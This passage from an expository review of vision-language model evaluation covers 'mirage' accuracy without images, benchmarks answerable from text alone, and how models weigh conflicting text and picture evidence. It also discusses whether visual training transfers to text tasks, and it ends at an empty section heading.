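mirage score = accuracy without the picture / accuracy with the picture

Four leading models kept, on average over six benchmarks, 70 to 80% of their accuracy when the pictures were missing. The table gives scores for three of these models on three of the benchmarks, calculated from the counts and accuracies that Asadi and colleagues report.

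| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 43.8% / 61.5% = 0.71 | 44.9% / 63.5% = 0.71 | 32.1% / 68.8% = 0.47 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 43.9% / 65.5% = 0.67 | 49.2% / 65.9% = 0.75 | 37.9% / 77.8% = 0.49 |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 47.9% / 76.0% = 0.63 | 49.6% / 68.0% = 0.73 | 44.6% / 81.0% = 0.55 |

Asadi and colleagues write that every model got more of its accuracy from the text than from the pictures, which would require every score to be above 0.5. By their own counts, Gemini 3 Pro scored just below 0.5 on two of the three benchmarks. On all three, it was the most accurate model with pictures and the least accurate without them. So a model that is better with pictures is not necessarily better at guessing without them, although Gemini 3 Pro may also have declined to answer more often.

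The mirage score takes no account of luck. Suppose a model answers 60% of four-choice questions correctly without the pictures and 80% with them. (These figures are invented.) Its mirage score is 60/80, or 0.75. But anyone can get 25% by guessing, so a fairer comparison subtracts that from both figures:

(60 − 25) / (80 − 25) = 35/55 ≈ 0.64

The correction matters most when there are few answer options. On yes/no questions, a model that could only guess without the picture would be right half the time. If it scored 70% with the picture, its mirage score would be 0.71 before the correction and zero after it. One of the six benchmarks, the radiology test VQA-RAD, consisted entirely of yes/no questions, so the averages overstate how much the models learned from the text.

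Even the corrected score does not show how the model reached its answers when it had the pictures. In the four-choice example, it might have used the picture for all 80 correct answers, including the 60 it could have got from the text. Most people could say what colour a banana is without looking, but they will probably look at a picture if they have one. A high score shows that the text is often enough to answer the questions, which may be the fault of the benchmark rather than the model. To find out which source the model follows, researchers need pictures that contradict the expected answer, though the results will then also depend on how strong the language prior is.

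### Benchmarks that give the answer away

Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, the model did better than the leading VLMs and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The comparison with radiologists is unfair, since they had not studied 100,000 questions written in the same way. But the result shows that a model can get the top score on an X-ray benchmark by learning the patterns in its questions.

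This problem affects many benchmarks. Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*, gave five fairly small models only the text of 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks and let them try each question eight times. They were right 66.7% of the time on AI2D, which asks about diagrams, and 51.2% of the time on MMMU, which tests expert knowledge. These figures include lucky guesses, but larger models might well have solved more.

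Yuan and colleagues then built a benchmark whose answers are harder to guess. They discarded questions that the five models usually got right from the text alone, which removed 40.7% of the total. They also discarded questions that nearly every model could answer with the picture, and questions with faulty answers or ambiguous wording. After this filtering, 96% of the questions from ZeroBench, a set of very hard visual problems, remained, but only 15.7% of those from MMMU. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of 27 models on the remaining questions, with 66.8%. The models' average score fell by about 20 points, but their ranking hardly changed. The fall does not measure how much the models had relied on text, because the researchers also removed easy visual questions.

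This kind of filter can become outdated. MMMU-Pro excludes questions that earlier text-only models could answer, yet the three models in the table still answered 45 to 50% correctly without pictures. Newer models may be better at guessing, or they may have seen some of the questions in training. Asadi and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro did better without pictures when the prompt named the benchmark, which supports the second explanation.

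The wording of the prompt can also hide the problem. GPT-5.1 usually did worse when Asadi and colleagues told it that the picture was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the picture out without comment. Benchmark designers who ask a model to guess in order to find questions it can answer without the picture will therefore probably miss some. Asadi and colleagues suggest that models exploit hidden patterns only when they behave as though there were a picture. But the extra instruction may instead have made GPT-5.1 more cautious, and the experiment did not test which explanation is correct.

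Asadi and colleagues address this problem by removing every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the picture. This left about a quarter of each benchmark. On the remaining MMMU-Pro questions, the three models scored between 67% and 73% with the pictures, so they were using them. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, they scored between 15% and 23%, about what guessing among five options would give. These low scores are partly due to the method, which keeps the questions whose wording points to a wrong answer. Still, the contrast suggests that the same model can make good use of pictures in one field and very little in another.

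### Removing part of a picture

Models can also depend on a picture without depending on the relevant part of it. Lan and colleagues randomly deleted 75% of the picture vectors before they reached the language model. On POPE, the accuracy of LLaVA and a small Qwen model fell by only about 3%. The encoder may have spread information from the deleted patches to the others, so they also blacked out three quarters of the picture itself. All seven models still scored between 76% and 81%. This is not necessarily a fault, because a person who can see a quarter of a bathroom can reasonably guess that it has a sink.

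The researchers then asked whether an object was in the picture after blacking out only that object. The largest Qwen model answered "yes" 90% of the time, compared with 96% for the original pictures. The black patch kept the object's outline, which may have been enough to prompt a "yes". When a black rectangle hid the outline and some of the surroundings, the figure fell to 74%. The researchers then used an image generator to replace the object with something unrelated, so that the right answer became "no". The models still answered "yes" between 27% and 63% of the time. Many of their answers reflected the change, but the rest of the scene often had more influence than the missing object.

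Yes/no answers conceal part of the effect. Lan and colleagues therefore also measured how strongly each model preferred one answer:

Δ = log p(yes) − log p(no)

If the probability of "yes" falls from 99% to 70%, the answer stays the same, but Δ falls from 4.6 to 0.8. When the researchers removed objects, support for "yes" weakened in roughly this way, often without changing the answer. Researchers who can read a model's probabilities should compare those as well as its answers. Otherwise they may conclude that a detail had no influence when its influence was just too small to change the answer.

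### Detecting mirages from internal states

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) tried to tell from the internal states of two open models whether an answer about a picture relied on that picture. They labelled an answer mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the picture, and non-mirage-like if the model, without the picture, said that it could not tell. They then trained probes to distinguish the two kinds of answer using the model's states when it had the picture. To stop the probes from relying on the topic, the researchers trained them on pairs of slightly reworded questions about the same picture.

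Simple probes on the network's main stream of information were right 57% to 75% of the time, depending on the model and the benchmark, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier given only the words of the answers was right 45% to 67% of the time. The network's internal states therefore seem to contain information that the wording does not, but in one case the probe was only about one percentage point more accurate than the classifier.

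Another kind of probe used the difference between the model's states with and without the picture, and it reached about 97% on VQA-RAD. This score is less impressive because the labels also came from comparing the model with and without the picture, so the probe had much of the information that defined the right answer.

The labels may also be wrong, because a model can use a picture that confirms what it would have guessed and still give the same answer. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are approximate and their evidence is correlational. They suggest two kinds of mirage, one in which the model answers from the words alone and one in which it forms something like a false image internally. Their main evidence is that the probes worked best on VQA-RAD, where the questions reveal little about the answers. Benchmarks differ in many other ways, so the distinction remains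 a hypothesis. To test it, researchers would have to alter the relevant internal states and see whether the model's answers change.

### Newer models

Developers have begun to run such checks themselves. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, the company used 500 prompts that referred to missing attachments or contained unfilled placeholders, and measured how often the model avoided inventing the missing content. This is a good test of whether a model notices that an input is missing, but it does not test whether the model uses an input that is there.

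Developers have since released stronger models than most of these studies tested, and mirages may now be less common. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, Ahmed and colleagues found that the rate fell from 45% in the 7-billion-parameter model to 28% in the 72-billion-parameter one. But developers can also lower the rate by training a model to recognise missing or blank pictures, as the experiment with blank pictures showed, without making it any better at using real ones. Researchers therefore still need to swap pictures and change details when they test a new model with a low mirage rate.

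### A thermal camera that passes

Suppose the team with the invented thermal camera runs all four versions of the check on its kitchen pictures. Without the thermal picture, or with a blank one, the model does no better than guessing. When the team swaps in a picture of another kitchen, the answers match the new picture. When the team edits one stove to look cooler, the model changes its answer about that stove and no other. The model passes all four versions, so the team can be confident that its answers depend on the thermal camera and on the right part of the picture.

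A model that had only learned to link bright patches to the word "hot" would also pass, because the team can make a stove look cooler in these pictures only by darkening its patch. Even a perfect result therefore wouldn't rule out a mere correlation. The team would learn more from a scene like the cold store, where a patch can be bright without being hot, or from giving the model other evidence about the stove that conflicts with the picture.

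## Measuring how the model weighs the new input against other evidence

A model can use a thermal picture but give it too much or too little weight. Suppose the picture shows a faintly bright stove, and the user says the stove has been off since yesterday. A sensible answer considers both, and relies less on the picture if it is blurry. The second check measures how closely a model follows this pattern, using the cue-conflict tests that psychologists developed for people.

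### How to run the check

For questions with a numerical answer, such as a temperature, the procedure has four steps:

1. Give the model each input alone, for many items, and measure its errors. The ideal-observer rule then gives the weight each input should get and the smallest error that a weighted average could achieve.
2. Give the model both inputs, but make them disagree slightly, for example by pairing a thermal picture of a 60 °C surface with a note that says 64 °C. Where the answers fall between the two values, on average, shows how much weight each input gets. Try both orders, since an ideal observer's answer would not depend on which input came first.
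3. Degrade one input in steps, for example by blurring the picture, and repeat the measurements each time. Then plot the model's weights against the ideal ones. A slope of 1 means that they change as much as they should, and a slope of 0 means that they don't change at all.
4. Give the model both inputs without a conflict, and compare its error with the error from the better input alone and with the ideal observer's.

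The disagreement has to be small because a large one suggests that the inputs describe different things or that one is wrong. An observer who concluded this would be right not to average them.

Switching between the inputs at random cannot improve precision. But a model that chose the right input for each item, following the picture when it was clear and the note otherwise, might make smaller errors than with either input alone, without averaging the two. Researchers should therefore also check whether individual answers fall between the two values or exactly on one of them.

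Many questions about pictures have no intermediate answer, such as what color a car is when the picture shows it as red and the text describes it as blue. For these questions, researchers can compare the probabilities the model gives to the two answers and measure how much each input shifts them.

### BayesBench

Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, ran tests of this kind on nine models. Their benchmark, BayesBench, has four tasks: judging the position of a marker on a line, the ratio of two lines' lengths, the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path, and the duration of a conversation from its transcript. The first three tasks come as text, an image or both. The text versions draw the lines with keyboard characters or describe the path in words.

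The benchmark has three measures. The first is the model's error divided by the error from always guessing the middle of the range. The second is efficiency, the ideal observer's error divided by the model's, so a value below 1 means the model combines the inputs less well than it could. The third is a consistency score, based on how often the model adjusts in the right direction when conditions change.

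GPT-5 Mini shows why accuracy alone is not enough. On the winding path, its error was about 0.01 with the text and 0.2 with the image. By the ideal-observer rule, the image should then get a weight of

0.01² / (0.01² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.0025

or a quarter of one percent. The model should in effect have ignored the picture, but the picture still influenced its answers. GPT-5 Mini was among the most accurate of the nine models, so a benchmark that reported only accuracy would have missed this. The result also suggests a practical risk, which is that adding a sensor could make a model worse at something it already did well.

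GPT-5 Mini probably got its near-perfect text score by calculating where each path ended from the written list of turns. Ma and colleagues told the models not to reason before answering, but GPT-5 Mini has no setting that turns its reasoning off completely. The model may have calculated less carefully when it also had a picture. If so, the text cue itself became less precise, so the model was not giving a precise cue the wrong weight.

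Llama-4 Maverick did better than the ideal observer, so an efficiency of 1 is a useful benchmark but not an upper limit. This is possible because the ideal is only the best weighted average of the two separate answers. A model that has both inputs at once might, for example, use the description to work out which part of the picture to measure. Ma and colleagues found that a flexible non-linear method predicted Llama-4 Maverick's combined answers better than weighted averages did.

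The consistency score concerns a different kind of evidence, the earlier trials that the models could see. Their estimates, like people's, tended to drift towards the middle of the range they had seen so far. An ideal observer relies more on such expectations when the current evidence is poor. Ma and colleagues made five changes that should have increased this reliance, including blurring the images, and gave a model one point each time its reliance shifted in the right direction and minus one each time it shifted in the wrong direction. Over three tasks, GPT-5 Mini had the highest total, about 12 out of a possible 15, but a model can evidently adjust in the right direction and still give a weak input far too much weight.

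This score is lenient because it ignores the size of each adjustment. It also partly tests instruction following, because one of the five changes was a prompt that told the model to "behave like a Bayesian observer".

### Claims of blind faith in text

Most research on conflicting inputs has measured only which input the model follows. *Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gave ten VLMs questions about pictures, each with a description that supported a wrong answer and a warning that the description might be unreliable. For everyday photographs, among answers that matched either the picture or the description, the share matching the description was 10% for Claude Sonnet, 27% for GPT-4o and 86% for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a small open model. Deng and colleagues called the tendency to follow the description "blind faith in text".

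The tendency can greatly reduce accuracy on practical tasks. In one test, models had to identify a company from a screenshot of its web page and the page's code, as a phishing detector might. When the code contained another brand's name, the accuracy of the open model Molmo-7B-D fell from 87% to 41%. Telling models to focus on the image hardly helped. But training LLaVA-NeXT-7B on only 1,000 examples, some with misleading descriptions, raised its accuracy on photographs with such descriptions from 29% to 71%.

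"Blind faith" is a poor description of Claude Sonnet, and other research has found the opposite preference, for images over text. Yan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text-Dominance*, tested ten models that accept sound as well as text and images. They gave each model a sentence, a picture and a recording about three different things, and asked what the example was mainly about. Eight of the ten chose the picture more than half the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it in 72% of cases and the sentence in 7%. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) also reports that models often favoured images over text in tests where the evidence contradicted what they had learned in training.

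The order of the inputs can change the result. In *Same Evidence, Different Judgments*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) swapped the order of a picture and a conflicting description while keeping the rest of the prompt fixed. Three open VLMs chose the answer that matched the picture 12 to 28 percentage points more often when the picture came last. Deng and colleagues had found the reverse, but in their prompts the instructions moved with the description. Li and colleagues tested both methods on one small Qwen model. Moving the picture to the end lowered its influence by 29 points with Deng and colleagues' prompt, but raised it by about 10 points when the instructions stayed in place.

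A percentage of this kind therefore depends on the layout of the prompt and the difficulty of each input, as well as the model's preference. In *When Modalities Conflict*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate preference from difficulty. They made pictures harder to interpret by shrinking or partly hiding an object, and text harder by replacing "the square is blue" with a statement that the square is the colour of a morpho butterfly's wings. They also measured how uncertain each model was when given each input alone. All six models became steadily less likely to follow the text as their uncertainty about it rose relative to their uncertainty about the picture.

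Zhang and colleagues define a model's balance point as the relative uncertainty of two inputs at which the model follows each half the time. A model with no standing preference would reach it when the two inputs were equally uncertain. Qwen2-VL followed pictures more often than the newer Qwen2.5-VL, but apparently because these particular pictures were easier for it. Qwen2.5-VL's balance point showed a stronger preference for vision.

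### A weighted sum of evidence

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, turned this into a formula that makes predictions. Suppose a text t supports one answer, a_T, and a picture v supports another, a_V. Their measure of the model's preference is

s = log [ P(a_T given t and v) / P(a_V given t and v) ]

A positive s favours the text's answer. By Bayes' rule, it is the sum of the evidence from both inputs and the preference the model had before it received either, π₀:

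s = log [ P(t and v given a_T) / P(t and v given a_V) ] + π₀

The next step needs an assumption. Once the answer is fixed, the text and the picture must be independent, so that P(t and v given a) = P(t given a) · P(v given a). The logarithm then splits into two parts:

s = e_T + e_V + π₀

Here e_T = log [ P(t given a_T) / P(t given a_V) ] is the evidence from the text, and e_V is the same quantity for the picture, which is normally negative because the picture supports the other answer. Researchers can infer e_T by measuring the model's preference when it has only the text. By the same reasoning, that preference equals e_T + π₀, so subtracting π₀ gives e_T. They can find e_V in the same way.

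Finally, Barua and colleagues allow for a model that gives one kind of evidence too much or too little weight:

s = β_T·e_T + β_V·e_V + π₀

An unbiased observer would have weights of 1. Unlike the weights in the ideal observer's average, these should stay the same when an input gets worse. For example, blurring a picture makes e_V smaller but does not change β_V.

Barua and colleagues tested the formula on four fairly small open models with 2,765 questions. They blurred the pictures in steps and replaced a growing share of the text's words with random ones, which gave 36 combinations. They fitted the two weights on the 11 combinations in which at most one input was degraded, then used them to predict the models' preferences on new questions in the other 25, where both were degraded. The table compares the formula with two simpler rules by R², the share of the variation in preferences that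 each predicts.

| Model | Weighted sum | Sum with both weights fixed at 1 | Following the more confident input |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

The weighted sum clearly did best, which suggests that the weaker input still affects a model's preferences when the other is more convincing. Letting the influence of one input depend on the strength of the other improved R² by at most 0.001. The same weights also worked when Barua and colleagues damaged the inputs in new ways, blacking out parts of the pictures and making the text vaguer instead of scrambling it. Three larger models gave similar results.

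This is good evidence because the formula predicted combinations it was not fitted to. But the picture came before the text in every prompt, and the results on order suggest that part of the text's weight comes from its later position. The researchers also calculated preferences from the probabilities of two given answers. The formula therefore describes a tendency that reasoning can override, since when the models reasoned before choosing between the answers, their choices agreed with the sign of s in only 75 to 82% of the cases in which they chose consistently.

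### An invented case of following the text

With this formula, a model can follow the text even though it gives visual evidence more weight. Suppose the model with the thermal camera has weights of 0.5 for text and 0.8 for pictures, and no initial preference. A user writes that the stove has been off since yesterday, which is strong evidence for "not hot" (e_T = 4.5). The thermal picture is weaker evidence for "hot" (e_V = −2). Then

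s = 0.5 × 4.5 + 0.8 × (−2) = 2.25 − 1.6 = 0.65

which makes "not hot" the likelier answer, at 66%. Someone who saw only the answer might conclude that the model was biased towards text, when it was biased towards pictures and the text simply provided more evidence.

If the user only thinks someone turned the stove off, e_T falls to 2.5. The sum becomes 1.25 − 1.6 = −0.35, and the probability of "not hot" drops to 41%. The model then follows the picture, although neither weight has changed. A model that always followed the more confident input would have followed the text both times, giving "not hot" probabilities of 99% and 92%.

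The invented numbers are close to real ones. On photographs of real-world scenes, Qwen3.5-4B had weights of about 0.48 for text and 0.71 for pictures, but it leaned towards the text, which provided almost three times as much evidence as the picture. On scanned documents, where the text provided only about 1.4 times as much evidence, the model leaned towards the picture.

In all four models, undamaged text provided between 1.4 and 3.8 times as much evidence as undamaged pictures, because researchers build these tests so that the text states one answer outright and the model has to find the other in the picture. Two of the three sets of questions used misleading descriptions from Deng and colleagues' benchmark, so much of the "blind faith" reported there probably comes from strong textual evidence. Some of it may be real bias, because Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave text about 1.4 times as much weight as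 vision on two of the three sets. Barua and colleagues suggest that the same rule could explain the preference for pictures in Yan and colleagues' models, but they did not measure the evidence in those models.

The formula may also explain why answers can change abruptly. In *Beyond Modality Preference* (2026), a Qwen3 model's accuracy with pictures alone declined gradually as the pictures became more blurred. When the model also had conflicting text, its answers shifted sharply from the picture to the text. A weighted sum would produce this pattern if s changed sign at a similar level of blur for many questions.

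### A marker on a ruler

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) used questions that a model could answer with a compromise between a picture and a sentence. Six open VLMs estimated the position of a red marker on a line numbered from 0 to 1. The sentence also gave the position, either exactly or as a range such as "between 0.4 and 0.6". The researchers blurred the marker in six steps and widened the range in six steps. In the conflict trials, the picture and the sentence disagreed by 0.05 or 0.10.

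All six models gave the picture more weight in the conditions where an ideal observer would, but they adjusted too little. The slope was 0.82 for the best model, Qwen3-VL-32B, and 0.11 for the worst, Phi-4-multimodal. These figures assume an ideal observer that takes the sentence literally, treating every position within the stated range as equally likely and every position outside it as impossible. If the ideal observer instead treats the range as a bell curve around its midpoint, the slopes rise to between 0.23 and 0.99. How far a model appears to fall short therefore depends considerably on how one thinks it should read the sentence.

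The models often did not compromise between the text and the picture. Depending on the model, 39% to 78% of the answers were exactly the midpoint of the stated range. An average weight of 0.3 on the picture could therefore mean that a model copied the text on most trials and read the picture on the others. Xie and Alanwar connect this to blind faith in text. The size of the conflict may also be partly responsible, because the marker was outside the stated range on 39% of the conflict trials. Averaging makes less sense when one source rules out the other, although the prompt did say that both described the same marker.

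The models also handled extreme cases badly. When Xie and Alanwar removed the ruler, which made the picture much harder to read, five of the six models gave the picture almost no weight (0.00 to 0.07, where the ideal was 0.02 to 0.20). When the picture was clear and the sentence was as precise as it could be, Qwen3-VL-32B still put 0.70 of its weight on the picture. This resembles GPT-5 Mini's mistake with the winding path.

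### A purple banana

A picture can also conflict with what a model expects from a word. In their other experiment with VLMs, Xie and Alanwar recoloured objects in photographs, so that a banana was purple or a stop sign green. They drew a box around the object and asked what colour it was, either naming the object ("What color is the banana inside the box?") or not ("What color is the object inside the box?").

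On otherwise unaltered pictures, naming the object lowered the probability of reporting the visible colour by 0.04 to 0.09. For objects with no typical colour, such as cars and cups, naming them made no difference or slightly raised it, so the drop came from the typical colours the models had learned for objects such as bananas and stop signs. As the researchers removed more of the colour from the photographs, the name's relative influence grew in five of the six models, as it should when visual evidence gets weaker.

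This effect is fairly small, and the models reported the visible colour 64 to 79% of the time. But the comparison probably understates how much the models relied on the usual colour, because it measures only the added effect of naming the object. A purple banana still has the shape of a banana, which can make a model more likely to answer "yellow" even when the question only calls it an "object".

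It also cannot show whether the models gave the name the right amount of influence. Xie and Alanwar tried to calculate an ideal answer from each model's expectations and its reading of the picture. Their method failed on objects with no typical colour, where expectations should hardly have mattered, and was wrong by as much as 0.32. They therefore report only the difference between the two questions.

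### Blending and copying

Barua and colleagues found that models blend evidence from text and pictures, while Xie and Alanwar found that they often copy the text. The choice of models explains part of the difference. Slopes on the ruler task varied widely between models, and the two models that read the ruler worst also adjusted their weights least. But both studies tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The weighted sum predicted its preferences well (R² = 0.87), and its slope on the ruler task was 0.69.

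The more important difference is that Barua and colleagues measured the probabilities of two answers, whereas Xie and Alanwar recorded the answer the model gave when it always chose the most probable next token. If the text gives 0.50, the picture shows 0.56, and the model assigns these answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, it will answer 0.50 every time. Its answer will look copied from the text, even though the picture has had a large effect on the probabilities. If the text became a little less convincing, the model would switch to 0.56.

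The tasks also differed in which answers were available. The sentence about the ruler contained a number, or a range with an obvious midpoint, that the model could copy. Barua and colleagues' test had no option between the two answers, so a model could not have given a compromise even if it had formed one. The test shows that both inputs affect how the model chooses between two answers, but not that the model merges them into one estimate. Someone who sees a marker at 0.56 and reads that it is at 0.50 might settle on 0.53, but a model that only weighs rival answers against each other would not necessarily do so.

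Most plausibly, these models usually weigh the answers each input suggests, and less often form a compromise between them. Zhang and colleagues' results support this explanation. When neither input had a clear advantage, the answer a model favoured often switched back and forth from one layer to the next. BayesBench complicates the explanation, because Llama-4 Maverick combined its inputs better than any weighted average of its separate answers. Researchers could test the explanation by recording the probability a model assigns to every possible position in the ruler task. If the model merges its inputs, the probabilities should peak between the two values, even if it sometimes copies the text.

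### What ideal weighting would show

Even perfect weights would not show that a model represents the object its inputs describe. A short program could use the ideal-observer rule to combine two readings of a stove's temperature, given their margins of error, without having any concept of a stove. Poor weighting also does not show that a concept is missing, just as people who gain no precision from combining two familiar depth cues can presumably still perceive depth.

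Good weighting provides some evidence for a grounded concept in the working sense, because it shows that different inputs bearing on the same condition can change the same answer. But the inputs may affect only that answer. A weighted sum fits these models very well, but it would also fit if the text and the picture each separately shifted the answer toward "hot" or "not hot", without first updating an internal state for temperature that other answers could use.

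How the model recognises an unreliable input also matters. Blur is visible in the picture, so a model can learn to discount blurry pictures without learning anything about heat. In the cold store, the thermal picture is sharp, but the camera has rescaled its brightness, so a bright patch is weak evidence that a pipe is hot. Brightness is still good evidence of which of two pipes is hotter. The team could tell the model about the rescaling, then ask whether a pipe is hot and which of two pipes is hotter, each time with a written note that contradicts the picture. The picture should lose influence over the first answer but not the second. A model that had only learned to discount blurry pictures would give the picture the same weight in both. Passing would be better evidence that the model connects brightness to temperature, although it might also pass by recalling what people have written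 about thermal cameras.

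## Checking whether the new input changes what the model knows from text

The third check tests whether knowledge transfers between text and thermal pictures in both directions. If a model uses a single concept of heat for both, it should be able to apply what it learns from one to the other. Training on thermal pictures might improve its answers to written questions about hot pans, and facts it has only read should help it interpret a thermal picture.

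### How to run the check

Researchers test transfer from pictures to words by giving a language model the same text-only tasks before and after visual training. The tasks should be ones that a picture would make easier, such as questions about shapes. Researchers also need to check how well the model did before visual training, because if it had already learned the answers from text, visual training would have little to add, and an unchanged score would not show that transfer had failed.

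The visual training must also have changed the language model's own weights. Without an image, the encoder and connector play no part, and the formula for a VLM's answer shrinks to

answer = LM( vectors of the question )

If developers keep the language model fixed and train only the other parts, its answers to written questions cannot change.

To test transfer from words to pictures, researchers leave a piece of knowledge out of the visual training and confirm that the language model knows it from text. They then show the model a picture and ask a question that requires that knowledge.

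In *A Failure of Imagination*, Singh, He and Linzen (2026) call a model weakly multimodal if it can answer questions about pictures but handles text just as it did before visual training. A strongly multimodal model also represents text differently after that training, and so does better on written tasks that are easier to solve by picturing something. A weakly multimodal model could pass both earlier checks, since it may rely on pictures and weigh them sensibly.

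### What language supplies without sight

People born blind know a good deal about how things look. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which blind and partially sighted people responded to colour concepts much as sighted people do. But knowing how colours relate to each other is different from knowing which things have which colours. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) discusses a 2019 study by Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny, in which blind adults had considerable trouble grouping animals by colour but agreed with sighted people much more about the animals' size, shape and skin texture.

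This would be odd if blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, because sighted people find colour the easiest of these features to describe. Kim and colleagues suggest that blind people infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Someone who hears that an animal is a bird can work out that it has feathers and a beak, but not whether it is red or brown.

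Blind people can also touch and hear things, which a text-only model cannot. But the model has processed far more descriptions than anyone could listen to. Xu, Peng and colleagues mention an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read as much text as GPT-3 was trained on.

Early research on text-only models found that they learn much of the structure of colour and space. In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that the arrangement of colour-word vectors partly matched a standard colour map, on which colours that look alike lie close together. A year later, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 written descriptions of worlds in which the directions or colours had been systematically changed. The model could work out which way was south in a rotated world from examples of some of the other directions, as Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues explain in *Cross-Modal Taxonomic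 Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models* (2026). A VLM that places orange between red and yellow may therefore have learned this entirely from text.

### Molyneux's question

In 1688 the Irish writer William Molyneux asked the philosopher John Locke whether a person born blind, who had learned to tell a cube from a sphere by touch and then gained sight, could say which was which just by looking. Both men thought not.

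Richard Held and colleagues tried this in 2011 with five children and teenagers in India, within about two days of surgery that gave them sight. Each felt a toy block and then had to pick it out by eye from two blocks. They were right 58% of the time, barely better than guessing. When they saw the first block instead of feeling it, they were right 92% of the time, so their eyesight was good enough to tell the blocks apart. Critics have replied that the patients might have matched patches of outline without yet seeing solid shapes, in which case they had no visual shape to connect with the felt one. The patients the team could retest did much better within days or weeks, without special training.

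The result suggests that people need a little experience of a new sense before it connects with what they already know. A VLM necessarily needs some too, because an untrained connector outputs vectors that the language model cannot use, so the model is certain to fail Molyneux's test at first sight. Testing what else carries over once the connector has learned some pairings is more informative.

### Ratings of 4,442 words

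Xu, Peng and colleagues asked four models to rate about 4,400 words on 18 scales and compared the answers with ratings from thousands of people. Seven scales were about properties such as how exciting a word is or how easy it is to imagine, which don't involve a particular sense or movement. Six were about how much people experience what a word refers to through a given sense, such as smell, and five were about how much they experience it through actions with a part of the body, such as the torso.

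The researchers then checked whether each model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other. They found no evidence of this in 16 of 28 comparisons on the seven general scales, 4 of 24 on the senses, and 2 of 20 on bodily actions. The six such comparisons on the senses and bodily actions all involved GPT-4.

Two of the models, GPT-4 and Gemini, had trained on images as well as text, so Xu, Peng and colleagues compared them with their text-only predecessors, GPT-3.5 and PaLM. If the images had helped, the newer models should have improved most on scales that go together with vision in people's ratings, such as "easy to imagine" but not taste. How strongly a scale was linked to vision accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement across the scales, and 26% of Gemini's.

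This is suggestive, but GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides its training on images, and OpenAI has not disclosed them, as Xu, Peng and colleagues acknowledge. They also report that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, did about as well as GPT-4. They take this as support for their conclusion about the limits of language models, but it also means that better training on text may be enough to produce much of GPT-4's improvement.

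The ratings are also an indirect measure of what a model represents, because a model could produce them by predicting what people would say. The researchers first asked the models how much they experienced things by smell or touch, but got replies that the models had no body, so they asked how much "human beings" experience those things instead.

### Shapes written as code

Singh and colleagues designed a written task that is easy for anyone who can see the picture it describes. Each item is a short program that draws between one and eight shapes, each a rectangle or a trapezium. Every command draws one straight line between two pairs of coordinates, and the commands come in random order. The model must count the shapes of each kind, and it gets a point only if both counts are right. Both kinds have four sides, so to tell them apart from the code, the model must find the lines that meet and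 then judge their angles.

The researchers used two minimal pairs, each a language model before and after visual training. The pairs were Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, and Mistral NeMo and Pixtral. In both pairs, visual training had changed the language model's weights, so it could have changed how the model handled text.

The visually trained models were about as bad at reading the code as the originals, whether or not they saw worked examples or could reason in writing first. They did far better when they got the finished picture instead, so they had learned to recognise the shapes. LLaVA would have made a third pair, but it was right only 6% of the time even with the picture, so its failure with the code is not evidence about transfer.

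A model's internal states could contain information that its written answers don't show, so Singh and colleagues also trained probes on those states. They trained one kind of probe to predict the number of rectangles or trapeziums, and another to match each program's vector with the vector of its picture, which came from an image encoder that had never trained on text. The probes worked better on the original models than on a network with random weights, so training on text had produced some visual structure. But they worked no better on the visually trained models than on the originals. The matching probes gave the same result with ordinary photographs and captions, so the artificial drawings are less likely to explain it.

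Singh and colleagues then tried to produce the missing transfer with a method called self-distillation. They made two copies of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. The teacher copy saw a picture, and the student copy saw only the code for it. Training adjusted the student so that its internal state at the point where an answer would begin matched the teacher's. Apart from a constant, the loss was

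L = Σ ‖s − t‖²

where s and t are the student's and teacher's vectors at that point, scaled to the same length, and the sum runs over all the layers. Neither copy received any instruction to count shapes, and the training never revealed the right numbers.

The student then counted shapes from code better than both the original language model and the VLM. It had trained on drawings with at most four shapes, but the improvement extended to drawings with eight. The gains were modest when the prompt included worked examples, and the student's score on a broad knowledge test fell from about 72% to 70%. Unlike the other models, the student had also practised on this kind of code, which may explain part of its advantage. Still, it had learned only to imitate the states that a picture would have produced, so those states evidently contain something that helps with counting shapes from code.

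A model could also do well on this task by calculating the slope of every line, without visualising anything, and stronger reasoning models may well do so. A high score would therefore not show that a model is strongly multimodal. The evidence comes from the difference between the two members of a pair.

### Written questions about the senses

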